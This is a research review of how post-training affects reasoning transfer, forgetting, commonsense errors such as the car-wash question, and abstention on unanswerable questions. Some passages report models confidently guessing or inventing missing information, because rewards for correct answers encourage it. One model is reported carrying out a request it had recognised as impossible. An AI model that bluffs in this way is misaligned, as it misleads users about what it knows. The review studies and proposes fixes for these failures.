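Public models differ in many ways besides their training subjects, so Hu and colleagues trained three copies of the same 1.5-billion-weight model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on other subjects, with 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics but lost 1.8 points on everything else. It improved at code, so the loss came from the knowledge-based subjects.

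When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. They count this as another failure to generalize because the gap between the two gains was about five points for both models. But the Llama model did improve outside mathematics, and such a gap mostly shows that training helps most in the subject being trained.

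The copy trained on less exact subjects got better at mathematics but worse at the knowledge-based tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that legal, medical and financial questions have too little in common for one method to work on all of them. Consistent with this, a public model's accuracy at checking claims against tables of general facts fell from 64 to 48 percent after it was trained on finance.

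### Subjects that need their own practice

Some exact subjects also gain little from training in other domains. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from each of six domains, one domain at a time. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science whichever domain they were trained on, but they improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on that same domain. A model trained on all 18,000 problems together did about as well in each domain as the model trained only on that domain, or better.

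The gap can be large on logic puzzles such as zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. The 7-billion-weight model trained on the full six-domain collection scored 39.4 percent on these puzzles. Two models that other researchers had trained on mathematics from the same starting point scored 1.0 and 0.6 percent.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found the same asymmetry in Qwen3-4B-Base, using 5,000 training problems from each subject. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on them raised the model's mathematics score by 24 points, nearly as much as the 26 points from training on mathematics. Training on mathematics raised the logic score only from 21 to 30 percent, while training on the logic problems raised it to 98 percent.

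Puzzles about liars can't have taught the model much mathematics. Both groups of researchers suspect that models had already learned the mathematics in pretraining and that almost any practice in reasoning helps them use it. Neither group tested this by changing the pretraining data. Part of the gain may also come from learning to give a usable answer, which practice in any subject could teach. Before training, Yang and colleagues' model scored 8 to 11 percent on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, so it was probably often failing to give a usable answer.

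The order of subjects also made a difference:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subject alone (three models) | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

In the third row, the model did badly in logic even though it was trained on logic last. Earlier training can evidently make a later subject harder to learn, besides the more familiar problem that later training can erase an earlier subject. Mixing the subjects avoided both problems but gave slightly worse results in mathematics. Yang and colleagues tested only one small model, so the best order could differ for another model.

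### Does reinforcement learning forget less than fine-tuning?

The losses that Yang and colleagues reported came from reinforcement learning, which many researchers consider gentler than fine-tuning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to more subjects than fine-tuning did and better preserved a model's other abilities. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined component skills such as calculating, listing cases and recalling facts. Reinforcement learning kept these skills in balance, while fine-tuning strengthened some and pushed others below their original level, although both methods changed a similar share of the weights.

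Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor* (2026), propose that reinforcement learning forgets less because it stays closer to the original model. To see how this could work, suppose a model approaches a type of problem by calculating 50 percent of the time, trying cases 30 percent, and answering from memory 20 percent. On the training problems, the first two methods always work and answering from memory always fails.

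Reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own successful attempts. If it removes the answers from memory and leaves the other two methods in their original proportion, the model will calculate 62.5 percent of the time and try cases 37.5 percent of the time. Now suppose a developer instead fine-tunes the model on solutions by a teacher who always tries cases. The model will learn to try cases 100 percent of the time. Both models solve every training problem, but the second has moved further from the original. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

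Σ p ln(p/q),

where q is the original share of each method and p is the new one. It is 0.22 after reinforcement learning and 1.20 after fine-tuning. If another task requires calculation, the first model will still calculate most of the time, and the second never will.

But if the other task requires an immediate answer from memory, both models will fail, so staying close to the original offers only partial protection. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified model that picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning keeps the original proportions among the strategies that training favors, but it can suppress a strategy that some other task needs.

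They also tested the claim on real models. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT the same 48,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. On 8 of 14 tests outside mathematics, the two models moved in opposite directions. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
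| Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

One of Qwen's new mistakes with tools fits the idea that training favored the wrong strategy. The task was to ask a search tool for five facts about axolotls. The original model made one correct request and stopped. The trained model made the same request, but then simulated further exchanges with the tool and repeated the request, so its answer was marked wrong.

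Qwen and Gemma started at different stages of training, so the comparison doesn't show an inherent difference between them. Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, while Qwen had only been pretrained. Some of Qwen's gains may come from learning to answer questions properly, which Gemma could already do. Cheng, Huang and colleagues would have needed to start both models at the same stage to rule this out.

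Fine-tuning did more damage, as Huan and colleagues had claimed. After training on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions, Gemma got worse on all 14 outside tests and Qwen on ten. But both models scored zero on one yes-or-no test, where guessing would get about half the questions right, so they had probably stopped answering in the required form. That is a serious problem in practice, but it is easier to fix than lost knowledge.

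The models had also made only one and a half passes through the solutions. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model for eight passes on mathematics solutions by the same teacher, its programming score rose from 37.5 to 55.1 percent. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, the programming score fell from 29.4 to 18.8 percent. Training length can't explain the whole difference, because the score in Ren and colleagues' experiment had not fallen even after one pass. The two teams also used different problems and test settings. Ren and colleagues compared the methods directly, with the same starting model, questions and number of updates. Fine-tuning produced higher scores on all five reasoning tests, although the two methods used different amounts of computation.

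Reinforcement learning probably causes less forgetting than short fine-tuning on someone else's solutions. But the evidence doesn't support the broader claims that reinforcement learning is safe for other abilities or that fine-tuning always harms them.

### Can later training reach what pretraining barely covered?

If practice mainly brings out abilities a model already has, pretraining should limit what later training can achieve. Testing this requires knowing exactly what the pretraining data contained, which is rarely possible with public models. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore trained their own small models, with 100 million weights, on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems.

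Each problem is a chain of arithmetic operations placed in a setting, so the same calculation can be about animals in zoos or teachers in schools. In one experiment, the pretraining data included problems of 2 to 20 operations in setting A but only two-operation problems in setting B. The researchers varied how much of setting B the models saw. They then used reinforcement learning to train every model on problems of all lengths in both settings.

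This practice failed to make the model competent in setting B when pretraining had included almost nothing from that setting, but it succeeded when about 1 percent of the pretraining data came from there. Zhang, Neubig and Yue judge success by whether a model solves a problem at least once in 128 attempts, with every step correct. They chose this measure because a model can do better on its first attempt merely by becoming more reliable at using a method it already had.

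A similar limit applied to problem length. After pretraining on problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations taught the model to solve some problems with 15 to 20. Practicing problems it could already solve did not extend its range, and it succeeded too rarely on problems far beyond its ability to learn from them. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the model can also be trained to predict text from problems close to those it will later practice. With the same total computation, adding this stage improved results on the hardest problems by 10.8 percent over reinforcement learning alone.

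So later training can extend a skill to a context that earlier training barely covered, but the earlier training must include at least some examples of that context. The 1 percent figure applies only to this artificial case, where counting animals and counting teachers require identical arithmetic. A contract dispute and an equation have much less in common.

With larger models, it is hard to tell whether training added a new skill or made a rare one common. In one programming problem that Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined, all 16 of Qwen's original answers compared every pair of positions in a text. After training, 11 of 16 used a faster search. The original model might still have found the faster method with more attempts, since even 1,024 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of nearly 0.3 percent.

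Their results with 1,024 attempts per problem were mixed. On a task that requires planning how to move boxes, training on mathematics raised the number of problems Qwen solved at least once from 34 to 51 out of 100. On AIME 2024, its success rate on a single attempt doubled, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. A difference of two problems could easily be due to chance.

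### What explains the disagreement?

The studies differ in nearly everything that could affect transfer:

| Study | Starting model | Training | Results on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Algorithmic puzzles | Algebra +29 points, geometry +22 |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 20,000 Countdown solutions | Science +9, instructions −3 |
| Hu and colleagues | Model with 1.5 billion weights, already trained to reason | 40,000 mathematics problems | Average −1.8 |
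| Cheng, Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 and 32 billion weights | 3,000 problems from one domain | Clear gains in mathematics, code and science; little in logic, simulation and tables |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 5,000 problems from one subject | Mathematics +18 to +24, logic +4 to +13 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT | 48,000 mathematics problems | Planning +12 for Qwen, −4 for Gemma |

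Pretraining coverage explains much of this, including why Qwen models improve so easily at mathematics after practicing almost anything. The controlled experiment shows that coverage can have such an effect. But coverage doesn't explain why practice in mathematics did not help with law and medicine, since the web contains plenty of text about both. Transfer seems to require relevant knowledge and a task that rewards the procedures the model practiced. Backtracking and checking help with a programming problem, but they may not help someone decide which of two medical findings matters more.

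The most neglected condition is the model's stage of training when the experiment begins. A raw model, or one that scores close to zero, can gain many points by learning to finish its answers in the expected form. A model that has already had reasoning training, like the one Hu and colleagues used, has less to gain this way and more to lose. As precautions, Cheng, Hao and colleagues continued each run until scores leveled off and repeated the tests with a larger model. A stricter control would reward the format alone, as Kabra and colleagues did with invented worlds, and count only improvement beyond what that reward produces. Without this control, the largest gains in the table probably overestimate how far reasoning transfers.

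Training length and the quality of solutions matter mainly for fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same mathematics problems, and its programming score fell from 37.5 to 20.4 percent. Someone who tested only those solutions could have blamed the drop on mathematics or on fine-tuning itself.

A developer who doesn't know what a model's pretraining covered can still train it on a mix of subjects, which worked well for Cheng, Hao and colleagues and for Yang and colleagues. But their mixtures, like the RLVE environments, contained only questions with a definite answer, so the models got no practice in declining to answer.

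## Why do strong reasoners miss obvious facts and answer unanswerable questions?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

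Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, asked 53 models the question within days. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 answered correctly when asked once. When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time, and 33 were never right. The reasoning in the wrong answers was that 50 meters is a short walk and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash, but still recommended walking.

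Some people get the question wrong too. The survey company Rapidata put it to 10,000 people for Opper, and 71.5 percent correctly chose driving. Respondents to this vendor's survey pressed one of two buttons, so some errors may be careless clicks. Still, only seven of the 53 models did better than the people.

### Distance outweighs the goal

To find out why models fail, Li and colleagues used seven models with public weights. For these, they could calculate the probability of each answer exactly, without having the model write anything first. Their score is

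s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive).

A score of 0 means both answers are equally likely, and a score of 2.3 means walking is ten times as likely as driving. With a car wash 100 meters away, six models favored walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 (odds of nine to one) to 13.8 (about a million to one). The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which scored −2.4, or odds of eleven to one for driving.

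The researchers then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, they asked the same question about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the café is close. A model that fully took the goal into account would favor driving to the car wash at every distance. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Car-wash score at 10 m | Coffee score at 10 m | First distance favoring driving, car wash | First distance favoring driving, coffee |
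|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.8 | 26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9 | 8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.4 | 6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

In all seven models, the car-wash scores changed with distance much as the coffee scores did, but averaged 2.0 to 10.1 points lower. The goal therefore counts in favor of driving, but in six models a short distance outweighs it.

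Li and colleagues also hid or replaced parts of the question. Changing the distance phrase moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal mostly had smaller effects, in either direction. The size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement text, so they base their conclusions on the distance test instead.

We can learn little from gpt-oss-120b about whether poor knowledge leads to poor judgment. It succeeded despite guessing so often on AA-Omniscience, but its success doesn't show that it has good judgment. Its preference for walking is weak even when the coffee is 10 meters away, so even a small effect from the goal is enough to make it favor driving. In Opper's test, where models also had to state their reasoning, it was right only once in ten attempts. It also came last of 14 models on a wider set of everyday questions with unstated constraints.

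### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also answer the car-wash question correctly because it always recommends driving. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. In one version, an unstated constraint rules out the tempting option, and the other version removes that constraint so that the tempting option is right. For example, a couch is too heavy to carry, but replacing it with a lamp removes the problem.

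Selectivity is the difference between how often a model chooses the option that the constraint requires when the constraint applies and how often it chooses that option when the constraint doesn't apply. A model that always recommends driving would get every car-wash question right but have a selectivity of 0. The researchers tested ten models in July 2026, and these are some of the results:

| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
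|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models acted on a constraint that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real constraint but often acted on an absent one. The human figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers kept only questions on which the same raters largely agreed.

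The models did worst on constraints that require an object to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They satisfied these 73 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent or more for other kinds, such as the constraint that a shop must offer the service. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

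Some models now handle such questions well. When an object had to be at the destination, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right only 47 percent of the time. The five models that passed Opper's test almost certainly didn't learn the answer from publicity, because Opper ran the test only days after the original post. Models trained later could have learned it from the discussion, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised some scores. Such exposure is less likely to explain success on new questions about other errands, especially if the model also chooses walking when nothing needs to be brought.

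Pairs of questions also make it easier to judge attempted fixes. On the wider set of everyday questions, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the share it got right in all ten attempts from 65.8 to 74.8 percent. On the pairs, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04, because the model more often applied constraints that were absent. Only one of twelve combinations of a model and an instruction clearly improved selectivity, by just 0.04.

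### Do the models know the relevant facts?

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models miss constraints because they lack the relevant facts. It introduces SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests to do things that can't work, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or refueling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes irrelevant numbers that could prompt the model to calculate something. A good response points out the problem instead of providing a plan.

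Of the 12 models in the test, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5 percent, and eight models did so in fewer than 30 percent. Models avoided the trap less often as the number of irrelevant figures rose. These rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote the requests until a strong model failed and kept the versions that made it fail.

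Many responses mentioned the problem and then carried out the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0 percent of cases and avoided the trap in 27.1 percent. Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2 percent of the time after recognizing a trap, but that figure leaves out the cases where it recognized the trap and refused. Including them lowers the rate to at most 62 percent.

The researchers then took such responses from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90 percent of the new answers were correct. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge but the task kept them from using it. This is convincing for these cases, but the models had mentioned the problem in all of them, so the test doesn't show whether they also knew the relevant facts when they didn't mention a problem.

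In the car wash example, the models probably have the relevant fact. The goal of washing the car lowered the score for walking in every model Li and colleagues measured, so each had learned some connection between washing a car and driving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 even described the situation correctly before giving the wrong advice.

Wu and colleagues found that a simple instruction to check whether a task is feasible made two models avoid many more traps. But every request in SaliTrap is a trap, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The instruction needs testing on feasible requests too, because similar instructions made some models overcautious on Li and colleagues' pairs.

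*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested a wider range of simple questions, 100 in total, of 20 kinds. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another asks whether to search online for help or call the provider when the internet connection is down. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering, scored highest at 80.3 percent. Eight models averaged 40 percent on questions like the one about the rental car, which were among the hardest.

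Extended thinking raised the overall scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by only about three points. It raised Claude's score by 33 points on questions about what a speaker really wants and lowered it by 20 points on questions about the exact scope of a word. These differences are uncertain because each kind has only five questions. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the published totals match three runs, which would make the 20-point drop a difference of three answers. Tang also calls the questions trivially easy for people without having tested any people, and the 71.5 percent in Opper's survey is a reason to be careful about that claim.

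If a model has the right knowledge and a reliable method, small changes to a question shouldn't affect its accuracy. Nezhurina (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, tested this with versions of a simple problem that have the same structure and difficulty. For example, if a girl has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does one of her brothers have? The answer is three, because the girl is his sister too. Many models' accuracy varied strongly between versions. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini did better than ordinary language models but were still unstable. The models handled control problems of a similar form, so trouble reading the text or the numbers doesn't explain the failures. Both reasoning models are now old, so this is weaker evidence about current ones.

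### Questions that have no answer

Unlike the car-wash question, some questions are ones a model should abstain from answering. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions. Some have no known answer, contain a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others are out of date, unclear or missing information. For example, an owner may ask how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The researchers also deleted the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question.

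The main measure was how often a model abstained when it should have, with expressions of uncertainty also counted as abstaining. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human graders on 88 percent of a sample. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion weights had nearly the same average score.

Kirichenko and colleagues studied how reasoning training affects abstention by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models that developers had built them from. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics, where one of them answered solvable problems more accurately but often made up the information missing from unsolvable ones.

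Both reasoning models had learned by imitating other models' written solutions, so this comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning does. Tülu 3 provided a better test because its developers released the model after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example answers and then on preferences between answers mostly improved abstention, except when a question lacked background information. Abstention fell after the final stage, which used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

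Longer reasoning didn't stop models from answering unanswerable questions. As the limit on one model's reasoning rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved more problems, but it declined to answer about as often on one set of mathematics questions and less often on another. Another reasoning model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often contained doubts that didn't appear in the final answer.

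Telling the models when to abstain improved results for both reasoning and ordinary models. These models were all from mid-2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date. But high hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience suggest that some newer models still guess too often.

### Why rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If it has a probability q of being right, guessing earns q on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even a one-in-a-hundred guess is better than admitting ignorance, so the training never favors abstention. If a wrong answer cost one point, guessing would earn

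q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

and abstaining would be better whenever q was below 50 percent.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of rewarding only correct answers. They used reinforcement learning to train four models on competition mathematics. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 percent of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems before training and 8 percent afterwards. The other three models also became less likely to decline.

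The researchers then replaced some training problems with unanswerable versions written by another model. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 are on a blackboard, someone erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. There must have been 69 numbers, and the erased one was 7. The unanswerable version doesn't say that the numbers start with 1, so other answers are possible. A model trained only on answerable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model that had also trained on unanswerable ones replied that it didn't know.

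The new scoring rule gave 1 point for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 point for "I don't know" on an unanswerable problem, and 0 for anything else. The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10 percent of the problems were unanswerable.

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | Accuracy on competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
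| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 55% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 57% → 47% |

Three models became far more cautious, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined many more unanswerable problems than it had before any of this training. The smallest model became cautious only when 30 percent of the problems were unanswerable. Accuracy fell most on the competition test, and most other losses were five points or less.

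When half of the training problems were unanswerable, three of the four models became clearly worse at ordinary mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy, for example, fell from about 55 to 45 percent. The scoring rule helps explain this. If a problem has probability u of being unanswerable, and the model has probability q of solving it if it is answerable, then answering scores (1 − u)q on average and declining scores u. For a model that can't tell which problems are unanswerable, u is their share of the training data. At 10 percent, declining scores higher only when q is below about 11 percent. At 50 percent, declining scores higher unless the model is certain to solve the problem. The trained models could partly tell the problems apart, but training with a large share of unanswerable ones still rewarded declining too often.

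The new caution also carried over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions after training with the 10 percent mixture, compared with 9 percent after ordinary training. Shi and colleagues think the model had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But they didn't report results on answerable factual questions, so the model may have declined most of those too. Some of the training problems may also have taught it to decline when it shouldn't. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged only about 87 percent to be properly unanswerable.

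### Rewarding a useful explanation

If an owner asks what dose to give a dog without stating its weight, "I don't know" is less helpful than explaining that the dose depends on the weight. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) therefore reward a model for explaining why it can't answer. On an unanswerable problem, the model earns 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing. For example, one problem asks for x² + y but gives an equation only for x, so the model has to point out that the problem doesn't define y. On an answerable problem, the model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for declining.

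This rule discourages unnecessary refusals more strongly. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem if it is answerable. Under Shi and colleagues' rule, declining has the higher expected reward once the model's estimated chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds 33 percent. Under the newer rule, that threshold rises to 60 percent if the model can identify what is missing and 83 percent if it can't.

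Liang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights, making about 30 percent of the problems in the reinforcement learning stage unanswerable. They report that it was much better than the starting model at abstaining and explaining itself, and that it was competitive with DeepSeek R1 on unanswerable questions. A small language model checked the explanations during training, so the trained model might learn wording that passes the check. The researchers chose a strict checker to reduce this risk and used a stronger model, o4-mini, to grade the final tests.

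### Which failures could broader data fix?

Broader pretraining can supply missing facts, so a developer first has to find out whether a fact is missing. In the earlier statin example, the developer could ask the model directly whether grapefruit interacts with some statins.

In the car-wash failures, the models seem to have the relevant fact but not use it. Tang suggests that models have learned from many examples that people walk to places nearby. The sheep-and-goats calculation suggests adding examples where a short distance is a misleading cue, along with similar examples where walking is right. None of the car-wash studies tested this by changing the training data. KataGo's training on ring positions suggests that fixing the failure this way could be difficult, because the program learned to handle particular rings but still lost to new ones. A model trained on car-wash examples might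 likewise still recommend walking to the tire shop.

When training never rewards a model for declining to answer, the training lacks breadth in its tasks and rewards. Shi and colleagues greatly changed how three models behaved by adding a small share of a new kind of problem, without adding any facts about the world. That remedy wouldn't fix the car-wash error, because the question has an answer and declining to give it would be no more helpful than recommending a walk.

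The causes can also overlap. When GLM-5.1 pointed out that a request couldn't work and then carried it out anyway, it already had the relevant fact. Its training may have rewarded completing requests more than questioning them, but Wu and colleagues didn't test how training affected this. A developer could test it by training two copies of the model on the same mix of feasible and impossible requests, rewarding only one copy for refusing the impossible ones, and then comparing both on new requests of each kind.

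## What happens when a broad model is trained further on narrow data?

Fine-tuning a model to improve it at one task can also change how it behaves on others. The model may lose some of what it gained from broad pretraining. For example, it may get worse at recognizing objects in artworks after further training on photographs. It may also apply what it learns from the narrow data too widely, as when training on insecure code leads a model to give harmful advice about everyday life. The developer may miss both effects because the model's score on the narrow task still goes up.

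### How fine-tuning distorts good features

An image model's last layer chooses a label using features, the numbers that earlier layers compute from the picture. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared two ways of adapting a pretrained model to a new task. Linear probing trains a new last layer and leaves the features alone, while full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The researchers tested the adapted models on familiar kinds of images and on ten sets that differed from the training images. In one test, models learned to recognize objects in sketches and then saw photographs, clipart and paintings of the same kinds of object. These are the accuracies:

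| Method | Familiar images, average | Ten shifted sets, average | From sketches to other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% |

Full fine-tuning scored two points higher than linear probing on familiar images but seven points lower on the shifted sets. To see how this can happen, suppose a program has to price fruit baskets at $2 per apple and $2 per pear. Pretraining has given it one feature, the number of pieces of fruit, and its last layer multiplies that feature by some number. The new training data contains only baskets of apples. Linear probing sets the multiplier to 2, which is also right for pears.

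Full fine-tuning might start with a multiplier of 0 and raise it together with the feature's apple weight. With very small training steps, it ends with a multiplier of 1.25 and an apple weight of 1.6, since 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. No basket contained a pear, so the pear weight is still 1, and the program prices a pear at $1.25. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Stopping training earlier would not help, because the pear price is even lower then. In their experiments, linear probing still scored higher than full fine-tuning on the shifted sets, 67.1 percent to 61.3 percent, even when they chose the best settings and stopping point for those sets.

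Starting with linear probing fixes the problem in this example. The multiplier is already 2 when full fine-tuning begins, so no error is left to correct and the features don't change. On real images, this two-step method had the best average accuracy, both on familiar images and on shifted ones.

The theory also predicts that fine-tuning changes the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. On a set of animal pictures, Kumar and colleagues found that the features of familiar images did change more, but only by about 13 percent. The two-step method changed both sets of features roughly a twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

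Full fine-tuning sometimes did better than linear probing on new images. It led by 92.3 to 82.7 percent when the new images closely resembled the training images, and by 71 to 66 percent on the animal pictures when the pretrained model was weaker. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on unfamiliar images closely followed accuracy on familiar ones. Using seven methods, they adapted a different pretrained model to one style at a time from DomainNet, the collection that includes the sketches, and tested it on the other styles. Kumar and colleagues' sketch test fits this pattern, because linear probing was also ahead on familiar sketches, by 89.4 to 84.5 percent. They suggest that full fine-tuning may have done worse there because they had only about 20,000 training images.

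The two-step method also has a limit. Suppose each basket has a ribbon that adds to the price, and the pretrained features don't represent ribbons. Linear probing will overestimate the price of the fruit to make up for the ribbon, so full fine-tuning still has errors to correct and can distort the features while correcting them. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies this situation in a small, idealized network and proves that if the last layer learns much faster than the rest throughout training, the network can learn the missing feature and keep the old ones.

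### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer can also repair a model after fine-tuning. If θ₀ stands for all the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ for the weights afterwards, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, use the weights

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. They tried this on CLIP, fine-tuning it on ImageNet and testing it on ImageNet and five sets of unusual images:

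| Model | ImageNet | Five unusual sets, average | Artworks and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% | 89.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% | 79.8% |
| Average of the two (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% | 89.4% |

The averaged model did better than both of the others in every column. This is surprising because averaging two networks trained from different random starting weights usually gives a network that does no better than guessing. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and seems to stay in a region where every mixture of the old and new weights works well. Wortsman and colleagues also looked at a simpler case, in which only the last layer changes. In that case, the original CLIP was more confident on most of the unusual images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ordinary ones, so the average tended to follow whichever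 model was better suited to the image.

A developer could not have told from ordinary test scores that fine-tuning had made CLIP less robust. A tenfold change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, shifted ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points but accuracy on unusual images by up to 8 points. This is an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the method only on image classification, and later work in that area supports it. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on one collection of bird pictures and tested it on another. Averaging the weights raised the score on the second collection from 71.6 to 82.3 and left the score on the first at about 91.

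Results for language models are less consistent. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B's average on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming fell from 62 to 14 percent after it was fine-tuned only to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Averaging the weights brought it back to 43 percent. But when the fine-tuning task was question answering, the averaged model still scored zero in mathematics and programming.

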